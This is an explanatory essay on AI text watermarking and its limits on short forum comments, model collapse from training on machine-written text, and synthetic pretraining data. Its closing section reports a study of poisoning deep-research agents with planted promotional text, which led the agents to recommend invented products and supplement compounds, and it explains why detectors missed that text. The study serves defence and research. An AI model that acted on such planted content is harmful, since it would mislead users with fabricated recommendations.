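A moderator or an ordinary reader cannot check a comment for either company's mark. Byrne (2026) reported in *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle* that the big companies were having difficulty letting people check whether their tools had produced a text. The article appeared on 2 December 2026, the day the transition period ended. Aaronson told Byrne he was "gratified" that the law had passed but "disappointed" by the lack of effective detection tools for the public.

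Companies have some reason to keep their watermark detectors private. OpenAI said it was keeping its detector off the public web because of missed watermarks and false positives, according to *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026). An open detector would also help anyone trying to remove or forge a watermark. *LLM Watermarking as Big Data Provenance* (Phan, Dang and colleagues, 2026) explains that private testing reduces the risk of forgery but requires outsiders to trust the provider's result. Some researchers are working on cryptographic proofs that would let a company show it ran its detector correctly while keeping the key secret.

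The secrecy also matters for privacy. When Anthropic announced its watermark, many users suspected that it could identify them. The published SynthID method puts no information about the user into the text, and Anthropic says that its mark cannot be traced to a person, an organization or a chat. But a company could give each customer a different key and identify the source of a text by finding the key that matches. Nemecek and colleagues point out that no outside test could show whether a company does this. There is no sign that Anthropic does, and it would contradict the company's public statement. People who comment anonymously still have to rely on that statement, and the researchers want independent audits of how companies manage their keys.

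### How far to trust a match

*Are AI Watermarks Valid?* (Dao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the guarantee watermarks offer about false positives is weaker than it sounds. Their great attraction over ordinary detectors is that the false-positive rate seems to follow from the mathematics. With the green list, for example, nobody has to collect human essays to find out how often chance produces 140 green tokens out of 200.

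A 1% false positive rate is usually an average over all the keys a company might have drawn, but the company draws one key and uses it for everything. Suppose nine keys in ten never flag human text and the tenth flags 10% of it. The average is 1%, but a company that drew the tenth key would wrongly flag human text ten times as often as it advertised.

The researchers tested 1,000 keys for each scheme on web text and computer code. For their reconstruction of OpenAI's detector, the average stayed near 1%, but some keys went well above it. This is probably because people reuse the same phrases, and an unlucky key may favor many of them. Repetition also spoiled Google's single-word hashes in 2011. Neither company has published its key, so outsiders can't tell whether it is a good one.

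For schemes whose false-positive rate is right on average across keys, they propose setting the threshold so that the average rate is at most 0.0025%. Then no more than 0.5% of keys can have a rate above 0.5%, because a larger share would by itself push the average over 0.0025% (0.5% of 0.5%). The chance of drawing one of these bad keys plus the false-positive rate of a good key is then at most 1%. This requires more text. In the green-list example, the threshold for z rises from 2.3 to 4.1, and a text with 70% green tokens needs about 103 tokens to reach it, up from 34.

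This correction does not work for the SynthID detector that Google probably uses, because that detector has no formula for its false-positive rate. Its makers set the threshold by scoring a sample of unmarked text, so the rate holds only for text like the sample. On Python code, the false-positive rate was higher than intended with every key the researchers tried. Forum comments also differ from most written prose, and nobody has published the detector's error rate on them.

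### Watermarks in online comments

In August, Kalina Bontcheva, a professor of text analytics who co-chaired the drafting of the European code, responded to complaints that watermarks make writing worse. She said that quality suffers only in very short texts, and that the drafters had discussed a threshold with the major providers and set it at 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*). The Reddit and Telegram messages in Trokhymovych and colleagues' data averaged 25 to 30 words, well below that threshold.

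OpenAI's test results start at about that length. Rijo reports that at a target false-positive rate of 1%, its detector caught about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and about 95% of 400-token ones. It did substantially worse on mathematics, where a writer has fewer words to choose from. In the green-list example, a 200-token text would almost never escape detection at that false-positive rate, so OpenAI's signal is much weaker than the example's 70% green.

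OpenAI gives no figure for a typical comment. If its signal shrinks with the square root of the length, as z does, a rough extrapolation suggests that the detector would catch about one in seven comments of 30 tokens. In a set of 10,000 such comments, 500 of them written by ChatGPT with the mark switched on, it would flag about 70 correctly and 95 wrongly.

Each watermark test finds only one company's text, so there are fewer comments for it to find than for an ordinary detector. If 5% of comments are machine-written and a fifth of those come from Claude, Anthropic's detector should flag only 1% of comments. The rarer the marked text is, the larger the share of flags that are wrong.

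Pooling short texts makes detection much easier. Twenty 30-token comments from one account make 600 tokens, more than the length at which OpenAI caught 95% of passages. A regulator could also pool a suspicious batch of consultation responses, as long as they do not repeat one another, since repeated phrases count the same chance matches several times. A positive result would show that the batch contained marked text, but not which responses had it. Pooling would not have helped with Britain's vape consultation, because the bots there only ticked boxes.

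Editing weakens the mark quickly. In OpenAI's tests, changing a quarter of the words cut detection to 17%. The evidence from each token depends on the tokens just before it, so changing one word also spoils the evidence from the next few tokens. Someone tidying up a chatbot's reply before posting it could easily change a quarter of the words without trying to hide anything. Nemecek and colleagues conclude from earlier research that marks of this family mostly survive light edits, and Anthropic says the same of its own.

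*PASA* (Ai and He, 2026) describes a watermark that is designed to survive rewording because it is tied to meaning. The program sorts the vocabulary into clusters of related words, and the key favors a cluster instead of a single token. If "overcast" and "grey" are in the same cluster, replacing one with the other does not weaken the mark. In the experiments, the mark remained detectable after another model had heavily paraphrased the text. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI says that it uses such a scheme.

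Anthropic says that a match can show only that Claude was probably involved at some point, and that it cannot distinguish text Claude wrote from text Claude heavily edited. Someone could forge a mark to make a sincere critic look like a bot, and would have a reason to do so if an official discarded every marked comment. A genuine mark can also mislead, as the Polish commenter's translation shows. The absence of a mark is even weaker evidence, since it could result from a human author, another company's model, a short text or a thorough edit.

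Models that anyone can download are the largest gap in watermarking. The schemes used by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all work when a program picks the next token, and a person who runs a model on their own computer controls that step. Companies that offer such models as a service can add a mark, but each will have its own key. Hof (2026), in *AI watermarking has a decentralisation problem*, imagines a hundred firms hosting the same open model. A reader would have to consult a hundred detectors to check one post.

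Combining all the detectors in one tool would make checking easier but would flag more human text by mistake. If each of a hundred independent tests wrongly flags 1% of human text, a human comment has a 63% chance of being flagged by at least one. Bringing the combined rate back to 1% means lowering each test's rate to about 0.01%. In the green-list example, the text would then need about 87 tokens to reach the threshold, instead of 34.

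The bots that Yannic Kilcher ran on 4chan in 2022 used GPT-J, a model he had downloaded and trained himself. Even under the present European rule, tests for every major company's watermark would not detect any of the bots' 30,000 posts.

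## What machine-written text does to the models trained on it

Machine-written posts that watermark tests and detectors miss can end up in the training data of a later language model. If developers then train the next model on that model's posts, errors could build up from model to model. Researchers have studied this loop since about 2023, mostly with small models, and disagree about how much damage it would do on the real web.

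### How posts become training data

Developers get forum posts by scraping (copying public pages in bulk) or by paying a site for access. In May 2024 Reddit agreed to give OpenAI access to its Data API, which lets programs read posts as people write them. Google had signed a deal with Reddit earlier that year. In the announcement, OpenAI promised to bring Reddit content to ChatGPT, and PYMNTS's *OpenAI and Reddit Partner on Data Licensing, AI-Powered Features, Advertising* reported that OpenAI would also train its models on that content. The companies did not mention financial terms, according to TechSpot.

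Buying posts from a forum does not guarantee that people wrote them, since Reddit itself missed 13 of the Zurich researchers' 34 accounts.

Machine-written text is already in the datasets that developers train models on. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) ran a detector on two of them, FineWeb and Nemotron. The estimated probability that a text was machine-written stayed flat until ChatGPT's release in November 2022, then rose sharply. The detector's errors make the level uncertain, but they are unlikely to have caused a sudden rise at that date.

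Machine translation contaminated the web earlier, which is why Google's researchers proposed in 2011 to mark their translations. In *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated*, Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2024) looked for content that appeared online in many languages and found the quality so low that machines had probably translated it. Such text made up a large fraction of the web content in languages that had little of it, and the English originals tended to be poor too. A model trained on web text in one of these languages therefore learns partly from poor translations of English that was often poor to begin with.

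The same developments have made human text harder to collect. Robyn Speer maintained wordfreq, a project that estimated how often people use each word in many languages, and stopped updating it partly because language models had filled the web with text that doesn't show how people use words. In *Why wordfreq will not be updated*, Speer adds that collecting large amounts of text used to be reasonable, but people now assume that the collector is training a generative AI system and are "quite rightly on the defensive". Some site owners block scrapers.

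### Model collapse in a bell curve

Model collapse is the loss of quality and variety when developers repeatedly train models on the output of earlier ones. It can happen even to a bell curve, a very simple model whose two settings are its average and variance (a measure of spread). Suppose the real data are the heights of 100 people, with an average of 170 cm and a standard deviation of 10 cm, so the variance is 100.

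1. Calculate the average of the 100 heights, and the variance as the mean squared distance from that average.
2. Throw the real heights away and draw 100 invented ones from the bell curve with those two settings.
3. Calculate the average and variance of the invented heights.
4. Draw 100 new heights from the new curve, and repeat.

The expected variance falls by 1% each round, because 100 numbers lie slightly closer to their own average than to the average of the curve that produced them. After 100 rounds it is about 37% of the original, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 6 cm. About one person in 44 in the real population is taller than 190 cm, compared with about one in 2,000 on a curve with the same average and the smaller spread. The average also drifts, by about 1 cm in a random direction in the first round.

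Statisticians usually correct for the shrinkage by dividing by 99 instead of 100, but this does not prevent collapse. The correction keeps the expected variance constant, but the variance in any one run still heads toward zero. Each round multiplies it by a random factor that averages 1, but equal gains and losses don't cancel, since a rise of 10% followed by a fall of 10% leaves 99%. After 100 rounds, a typical run keeps only about 36% of its variance, compared with about 13% without the correction. The average stays the same because the variance grows in a few runs. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally plotted 25 corrected runs with 100 samples each in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024), and the standard deviation tended to zero in all of them.

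They also calculated that a bell curve's spread disappears after roughly as many rounds as there are samples, so a model fitted to a billion samples would need about a billion rounds.

Rare items can disappear much sooner. Suresh and colleagues modeled a text as a bag of words and found that a word occurring λ times in the original has at least a 1 − e^(−λ/k) chance of still being there after k rounds. A word that occurs 10 times is guaranteed a 63% chance of surviving 10 rounds, but only about a 10% chance of surviving 100. A word that occurs 1,000 times is almost certain to survive 100 rounds. On a forum, unusual opinions, rare dialect words and answers to questions that few people ask would disappear first.

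### The language-model experiment

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) published the best-known experiment on language models in *Nature*, as *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They took OPT-125m, a small model from Meta with 125 million parameters, and trained it further on a collection of Wikipedia articles. Then they gave it each block of 64 tokens from the collection and had it write the next 64, which produced an artificial collection of the same size. They trained the next model on that, and continued to the ninth generation. They ran the sequence five times.

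When each generation's training data included none of the original articles, the models' perplexity on real Wikipedia text rose from 20 to 28. When it included a random 10% of them, the models' performance fell only slightly.

The samples deteriorated more visibly. Given a passage about who designed medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model wrote about the world's largest populations of black-tailed, white-tailed, blue-tailed, red-tailed and yellow-tailed jackrabbits. But the model trained on real articles was already weak, and its continuation contradicted itself by dating an 18th-century church to the late 19th century.

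Later models mostly produced text that the first model would have given a high probability, as the bell curve example predicts. They also produced some text that it would almost never have produced, such as the jackrabbit text. The researchers suspected that repeated phrases were causing the problem, so they penalized repetition, but this made the models worse, with perplexity double that of the original model.

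The researchers generated text with beam search, which probably sped up the decline because it looks for the most probable continuation as a whole and so leaves out unlikely wording from the start. Chatbots usually generate text with more randomness.

### Adding to the real data instead of replacing it

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that existing text stays online after a model is trained on it. They trained small language models, with 9 million to 125 million parameters, on a collection of simple children's stories. Each model then wrote a new collection of the same size. In one version of the experiment, the next model learned only from the new stories, while in the other it learned from the original stories and all those generated so far.

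The error on held-out stories rose from one generation to the next with replacement, but stayed level or fell with accumulation. This held for every model size and both temperatures tested, although with replacement the error rose faster at the lower temperature. Because the accumulating models had also seen more data, the researchers ran a third version in which the training set grew just as fast but contained only generated text. Those models still got worse, but more slowly than with replacement.

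A simple average shows why the three versions differ. Suppose someone estimates a population's average height from 100 real people, and call the expected squared error of that estimate one unit.

If invented heights replace the real ones, the program draws 100 numbers around the first estimate and averages them to get a new estimate. The new estimate contains the old error plus about one unit of new error, and each further round adds another unit.

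If the invented heights are added to the real ones, the second fit averages 200 numbers. The fresh error affects only half of them, so it moves the estimate half as far and adds a quarter of a unit of squared error. In the third fit, the newest numbers are a third of the data and add a ninth of a unit. The total squared error is 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 and so on, which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64.

| Data used for each new fit | Error after 1 fit | 2 fits | 10 fits | 100 fits |
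|---|---|---|---|---|
| The newest 100 invented heights | 1 | 2 | 10 | 100 |
| Invented heights only, with 100 more in each fit | 1 | 1.5 | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| All real and invented heights so far | 1 | 1.25 | 1.55 | 1.63 |

Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved that the error stays bounded for linear models, which predict a number from a weighted sum of inputs. Dey and Donoho (2024), in *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse*, found the same limit, π²/6, for a much wider family of statistical models.

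The evidence for language models is more limited. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the children's stories that served as real data, so the experiment did not include the variety of human writing that collapse is supposed to destroy. In a parallel test with images of faces, accumulation slowed the damage, but the error still rose slowly and the generated faces lost details such as glasses. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) cites a later proof that accumulation avoids collapse only under certain mathematical conditions.

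### Which assumption fits the web?

Accumulation is much closer to what happens on the web than replacement is. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that real text stays online when machine-written text joins it, and that the leading companies already hold copies of the web from before ChatGPT. Schaeffer also worked on the accumulation study. They add that the simple theory some researchers use to predict total collapse also implies that, with a quadrillion tokens of public text, people could train trillions of models before noticing the collapse.

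But the theory of accumulation assumes that each round adds a similar amount of machine-written text, and some of the proofs fail if the amount grows faster than that. The machine-written share of web pages has risen faster since 2025. Developers also select only some of the text they collect for training. Experiments suggest that error levels off in that case too, but nobody had proved it when Schaeffer and colleagues wrote.

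Old archives also don't help with new subjects. A programming language released in 2026 has no human discussion from before ChatGPT, so a developer has to learn about it from the current mix of human and machine writing.

*Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) reports the strongest opposing result. In a regression setting, if even 1% of the training data is synthetic, meaning generated by a model, larger training sets can stop improving the model trained on them.

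This can be true even when the error is bounded. In the example of heights, accumulating for 100 fits produces 10,000 numbers and an error of 1.63 units, whereas an average of 10,000 real heights would have an error of 0.01 units. The machine-written data did no great harm, but collecting a hundred times as much of it did not improve the estimate.

How much a small contamination matters depends on how accurate the model already is. Suppose 1% of the heights come from a flawed model whose average is 1 cm too high. The combined average will be 0.01 cm too high however many heights somebody collects. With a thousand heights nobody would notice, because chance would move the average by about 0.3 cm. After about a million heights, the chance error is also about 0.01 cm, and more data barely helps. Companies training on trillions of tokens could in principle reach a similar limit, although nobody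 has measured where it lies for a large language model.

*Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) confirms that training on a mixture of real and synthetic data leaves an error floor. It also proves that a two-stage training procedure avoids this floor, but the developer must know which data are synthetic. *SynthSentry* (2026) similarly objects that most published remedies assume a developer controls the whole loop, knows which model produced the text, or has reliable labels. A developer who scrapes a forum lacks that control, knowledge, and labeling.

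A detector could supply rough labels. Its false positives would matter less here than in moderation, because nobody is accused when 1% of human posts are left out of a training set. But if the detector tends to flag one group of writers, removing their posts would reduce the variety the filter is supposed to protect. A company could also remove text that carries its own watermark.

#### Eight definitions

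Much of the disagreement is about what counts as collapse. Schaeffer and colleagues went through 28 papers and found eight definitions, some incompatible. Some researchers count any increase in error as collapse. Others variously require that error grow without limit, that the variety of outputs shrink to nothing, or that rare cases disappear.

In one experiment with generated faces, a standard measure of error doubled by the fifth generation and then leveled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited the same graph as evidence that accumulating data avoids collapse. The *Nature* experiment is similarly ambiguous. Schaeffer and colleagues note that in an earlier version, perplexity rose and then settled at 12.5 to 50% above the first model's.

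They expect that training on the web will not make future models useless but will make them lose some rare data, though they don't know how much or how fast. This is a reasonable reading of the evidence, and it agrees with part of Shumailov and colleagues' warning. They too were most concerned about low-probability events, which often matter most to marginalized groups. The loss would be easy to miss because a model's average score can stay level while it gets worse at rare cases.

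### Training on machine-written text on purpose

Developers now deliberately generate large amounts of training text. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) describes two main methods. In rephrasing, a model rewrites a real web page, perhaps in the style of an encyclopedia or as questions and answers. In the textbook method, a model writes new teaching material without starting from a particular document.

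Rephrased web text works well as training data. For *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026), researchers at the AI company Hugging Face and the University of Sheffield generated more than a trillion tokens in controlled experiments. Models trained on web text rewritten as tables, math problems, question lists and tutorials beat models trained on carefully selected web pages. Rewriting models larger than one billion parameters, a small size by current standards, brought no further benefit.

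The method is already in commercial use. *BeyondWeb* (2025), by the data company DatologyAI, reports that its rephrased text was part of the 7 trillion tokens used to train AFM4.5B, a model from Arcee AI. DatologyAI sells this kind of service, but *It's All Training* (2026), from the French company PleIAs, lists Nvidia, MiniMax and the makers of Kimi among the developers that used rephrasing for recent models.

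PleIAs trained models only on generated text. Its corpus, SYNTH, has almost 80 billion tokens, mostly questions, reasoning and answers that models wrote from about 58,000 Wikipedia articles. PleIAs compared a SYNTH-trained model of about 600 million parameters with two others of the same design, one trained on English Wikipedia and the other on web documents. The SYNTH model scored 16 to 17 percentage points higher on multiple-choice tests and 11 to 14 points higher on open-ended ones, even after the other two had received extra training in following instructions.

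These results do not refute the collapse experiments, because the generated text came from real documents and went through only about one round of generation. The rewriting models had also learned from human text. PleIAs' result is for very small models, which did much worse on tests that needed broad knowledge of the web than a comparable model trained on far more text.

The loss of variety appeared here too. When PleIAs prompted a single large model for questions, the phrasing narrowed to a few patterns even when the instructions changed. The company instead trained a separate model to write questions and randomly set each question's type, difficulty, style and intended reader. About a fifth of the questions called for a refusal, a correction or a hedged answer, because a model trained only on confident answers learns always to give one. Microsoft's Phi models had earlier relied heavily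 on generated textbooks, and later versions brought back selected web pages.

Spammers' posts are not prepared this way. They may contain invented facts, they often repeat one another, and nobody checks them against a source. Good results from training on prepared text are therefore weak evidence that scraped machine-written posts are harmless, but they do show that text is not bad training material just because a machine wrote it.

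### Has any deployed model suffered?

Nobody has publicly shown that a deployed language model became worse because of machine-written text in its training data. Models have improved greatly since 2022 while the machine-written share of web pages grew to about a quarter, so any damage has been smaller than the gains from other changes.

Machine-written text could therefore be harming models in ways the usual tests miss. To measure the harm, a company would have to train two versions of a large model, one with the machine-written text and one without, and compare them on rare subjects as well as on the usual tests. This would be very expensive, and companies rarely publish what their training data contain. The harm would probably be easiest to find in a language with few speakers online, where bad machine translations outnumber pages written by people and there is little older text to train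 on instead.

### Planted posts

Machine-written posts can affect a chatbot's answers even if the chatbot was never trained on them. Many chatbots now search the web while answering, so a post can affect their answers as soon as a search engine finds it. Google's AI summaries once recommended adding glue to pizza sauce, apparently because of an 11-year-old joke on Reddit.

That joke was an accident, but someone could plant a post deliberately. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, tested this at Cornell Tech with three open-source research agents, which are programs that run many web searches and write a report with sources. They asked the agents 176 questions on 11 topics, such as restaurants, antivirus software and canceling a subscription. Their software intercepted the search results and added about 13 words promoting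 an invented product or business to the extract from one public discussion page, so they posted nothing online.

| Research agent | Runs in which the search returned the altered page | Reports that named the invented product, as a share of all runs | The same, as a share of runs that returned the page |
|---|---|---|---|
| STORM | 76% | 37% | 49% |
| Co-STORM | 61% | 31% | 51% |
| OmniThink | 57% | 22% | 38% |

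The widely quoted range of 38 to 51% comes from the last column, which counts only runs in which the agent received the altered text. Across all runs, about a fifth to a third of the reports (slightly more for STORM) named something that did not exist. The results depended heavily on the subject. The agents readily recommended a fictitious roadside assistance service but rarely repeated a promotion for an unknown cryptocurrency.

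The attack works because agents researching the same subject keep returning to the same few discussions. Pages that the public can write or edit made up 17 to 23% of the pages the agents found, and more than half of those were on Reddit.

All three agents used GPT-4o mini, a small model that was old by 2026, so the rates may not apply to current chatbots. The researchers did not attack OpenAI's or Google's research agents, because this would have required posting false claims on the live web, but they did count those agents' sources. About 12% of the citations by Google's agent were to public discussion or video sites, compared with three of 748 for OpenAI's. Google's agent looks more exposed, though the citation counts don't measure how often either agent would accept a planted claim.

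After an early version of the paper became public, moderators of Reddit forums on medical supplements realized that people were already trying this on their forums, and changed their moderation practices. The researchers then simulated an attack with 460 questions based on posts from such forums. An invented compound appeared in 46 of the reports (10%). This may be the most dangerous attack they tested, because people ask such questions before deciding which supplements to take.

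Moderation could lower these rates considerably, since a post deleted within an hour may never reach a search engine. The researchers did not measure how long planted posts would survive. Reddit also blocks simple programs from reading its threads, but that offers little protection because the agents still get short extracts from them in search results. When the researchers gave the agents whole threads from an archive, where planted text was at most 4% of the words, 18 to 31% of all reports still named the invented product.

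Detectors did not help. Some filters look for text with unusually high perplexity, because earlier attacks on search systems often used garbled strings of words. The planted sentences were more fluent than the ordinary posts around them, so such a filter would have removed people's comments and kept the advertisements. The detector Binoculars scored an AUROC of only 0.65.

Blocking public discussion sites altogether stops the attack on those sites. When the researchers did this with Co-STORM, a rating of its reports fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. They argue that the rating mostly measures how well a report is written and misses the value of first-hand accounts. For example, someone trying to cancel a Comcast cable contract may learn more from a customer who has done it than from Comcast's help page.
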